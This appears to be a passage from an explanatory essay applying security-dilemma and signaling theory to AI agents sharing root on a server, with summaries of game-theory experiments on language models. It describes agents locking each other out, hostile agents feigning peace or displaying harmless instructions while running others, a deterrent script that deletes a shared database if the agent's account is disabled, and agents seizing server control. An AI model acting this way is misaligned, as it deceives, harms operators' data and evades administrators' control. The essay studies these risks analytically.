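An observer has to allow for peaceful agents that refuse to give up their rights because they need them for work. Suppose the observer sees a 14 percent chance that an agent is hostile, as in the earlier example after one lockout. If 90 percent of peaceful agents and 5 percent of hostile ones would give up their rights when asked, agreement lowers the estimate to below 1 percent and refusal raises it to about 60 percent. But if half of all peaceful agents need their rights for work, refusal raises it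 only to about 23 percent.

### Concessions open to an agent

An agent has several ways to show restraint, and they differ in how well the other side can check them.

| Act | What a hostile agent would lose | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Giving up administrator rights** | The power to disable other accounts | Mostly. It can read the list of administrators, but a hidden account or scheduled task could restore the rights |
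| **Handing a key to a third party** | Unsupervised access | Partly. The third party can confirm that it has the key, but not that the agent kept no copy |
| **Removing its own kill scripts** | An automatic weapon, until it starts another | Partly. An agent that can list every process can see that a known script has gone, but a disguised one may remain |
| **Accepting a lock that expires** | The chance to act before the lock runs out | Yes, if a service outside both agents enforces the lock and displays the expiry time |

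Some of these gaps are easy to close. The third party can replace the key, so any copy the agent kept stops working. The server's owner can remove administrator rights through the cloud provider's controls and search for hidden accounts at the same time.

Removing a kill script is the weakest signal in the table, since an agent with root can write another in seconds, but it is still worth doing because it stops the damage. An expiring lock, such as a Kubernetes lease, cannot leave an agent stuck. But a patient attacker can wait ten minutes for the lock to expire, so a short lock is weaker evidence of intentions than a permanent loss of rights.

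### Gestures that expose their maker

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, objects that a gesture large enough to convince others often makes its maker more vulnerable if they turn out to be hostile. Better defenses don't solve this, because hostile states then adopt defenses too, and a peaceful state has to concede a lot to stand out. Montgomery finds that a state can safely reveal its motives only when observers can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage.

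Two agents with root on one server are far from that condition, because either can easily attack the other. Suppose that an agent without administrator rights would lose 10 if the other agent proved hostile. If it puts the chance of hostility at 14 percent, its expected loss from an attack is 1.4. The ordinary loss of 1 from giving up the rights brings the total to 2.4, so an agent that values trust at 3 would still give them up. After a second lockout, it puts the chance at 32 percent, and the total rises to 4.2. The agent then keeps its rights, although reassurance is needed more than before.

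One reply is to give up only the means of attack, as Gorbachev said his remaining divisions would. An administrator can let the database agent restart and back up the database but block it from disabling accounts. The administrator has to choose the permitted commands carefully, because some programs, including many text editors, let a user who runs them as root open a full root session.

If the owner instead offers to remove both agents' administrator rights at the same time, a peaceful agent can accept without facing a rival that still has them, while a hostile agent has a reason to refuse.

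Another reply is to make concessions in stages. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), calling it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a peaceful step and carries it out without a prior agreement, then invites the other to respond. Each step is small and reversible enough not to endanger the side that takes it, as the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains, but it has to be large enough for the other side to notice. Later steps take more risk only if the other side responds. One of Osgood's examples, from a talk reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), was to make the American early warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

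President Kennedy drew on these ideas in 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, spoke of a "policy of reciprocal example", according to Russia Matters. The two countries agreed at the United Nations to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood, 2021) credits George H. W. Bush with using the same approach later.

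An agent could announce that it will pause its watchdog for ten minutes at 14:00. If the other agent pauses its own, the first could delete its kill script, and then give up the power to disable accounts. But a hostile agent could also pause its watchdog to earn trust and attack later. Small steps are safe partly because the agent gives up little, which also makes them weak evidence of peaceful intent.

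### How large the first step should be

Kydd's model shows how to balance these two dangers. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents it with simple payoffs. Two parties meet twice and each time choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the other gets −1. A peaceful party gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when only it defects. A hostile party gets 1 when both cooperate and 2 when only it defects.

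Let *t* be the chance that the other party is peaceful, and let the first meeting be worth α times as much as the second. Suppose that peaceful parties cooperate in the first meeting and hostile ones defect, and that anyone who defects in the first meets only defection in the second. Then

- a hostile party gets 2α*t* by defecting at once, and α(2*t* − 1) + 2*t* by pretending to be peaceful and attacking in the second meeting;
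- a peaceful party gets α(3*t* − 1) + 2*t* by cooperating, and α*t* by defecting.

Pretending to be peaceful is not worthwhile when α is greater than 2*t*. Cooperation is worth the risk to a peaceful party when α is less than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), or at any α if *t* is at least one half. If *t* is one third, the first meeting should be worth between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. If *t* is 10 percent, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25 times. Kydd is therefore right that a suitable first step exists at any level of distrust, but deep distrust leaves little room for error in choosing it.

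Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money in pairs. As predicted, peaceful pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first had been moderately important. Cooperation in the first round was also better evidence that a player was peaceful when that round's stakes were higher. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative moves came from peaceful players, but when it was worth twice as much, nearly 85 percent did.

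However, the players trusted each other much less than the theory predicted. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with moderate stakes. This gives some support to pessimists such as Rosato, who argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that the dilemma almost always drives great powers to compete. Concessions are therefore likely to work better early in a dispute between agents, before several lockouts have destroyed most of the trust.

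### Agents that can be copied, reset or replaced

Some concessions are easier to check in software than Gorbachev's were. NATO had to wait for trains full of tanks to leave, but a program can read a server's list of administrators every minute and raise an alarm if it changes.

Promises are a bigger problem, because an operator can change the agent that made them. Anthropic notes that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will" (forking means making a copy that runs separately). A copy made before the promise did not agree to it. If the operator erases the agent's memory, the agent has no record of the promise, and a newer model may read the promise in its notes but give it less weight. Removing a permission from an account avoids all three problems, because the limit applies to whatever runs under that account. The other side should still check every account the operator controls, because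 one copy could give up a permission that another keeps.

Reputation has the same weakness. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines markets in which an agent, or whoever controls it, can betray a partner and return under a new identity. Suppose an operator could gain 20 from a betrayal, and its agent's reputation is worth 100 in future business. If the operator cannot escape the bad record, it loses 80 overall by betraying. If it can create a new identity and rebuild the agent's reputation for 15, it gains 5. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists another safeguard, binding commitments such as smart contracts, which are agreements that a program carries out automatically.

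Agents might instead show each other their code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models that write programs to play for them, where each program can read its opponent's code before acting. This was difficult for earlier programs. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysis of opponents' code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored it. Language models can probably read code better, but a language-model agent's behavior also depends on its model, and its instructions don't reveal how the model will act on them. A hostile agent could also show harmless instructions while running on different ones.

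Hammond and colleagues call binding commitments "dual-use" because the ability to make believable promises also makes threats believable and can enable extortion. An agent that can bind itself not to attack could also install a script, outside its own control, that deletes a shared database if anyone disables its account. The script might deter an attacker, but it would also delete the database if an administrator disabled the account by mistake.

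### Experiments with language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested Kydd's idea directly, by having one language-model agent make a visible, costly concession and measuring whether another agent then trusts it more. The closest studies examine promises, contracts and free messages.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play a board game. Players use up colored chips to move and often need colors that only their partner has. They could promise to supply the chips for some of each other's later moves. On average they failed to keep 32 percent of these promises, in some cases because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B, so it is hard to judge how far to trust a promise from an unknown model.

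When a program enforced agreements about particular squares, the average joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players finished 46 percent of the time with these contracts, 61 percent with no contract and 79 percent with the program. The players seemed to rely too much on the ordinary-language contracts, which often covered too few squares, and so made fewer of the extra deals they needed.

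Enforcement also did better than reputation in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four games where each player is tempted to exploit the others. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7% |
| **Reputation, with new partners each round** | 23–32% |
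| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% |
| **A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it** | 70% |
| **Contracts that pay players for particular actions** | 80% |

These games are mainly about greed, so they do not show how well the same arrangements would reduce fear. But Tewolde and colleagues also tried the Stag Hunt, the model for the basic game, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly had trouble reaching the better outcome.

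Fear has a larger role in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a repeated security dilemma. When the models could send public messages, they struck each other at the same time less often, and a larger share of the remaining wars had only one attacker. This is roughly what we would expect if messages that require no sacrifice calm only the parties that strike out of fear.

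It is also unclear whether models would offer concessions without prompting. No model chose a concession in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. This may be partly because the scoring rewarded escalation. The models may also have thought that any concession would ruin their reputation, or their training may have made it harder for them to give in than to escalate. In Anthropic's migration test, the agents that restored their rivals' access did so only after they had won control of the server.
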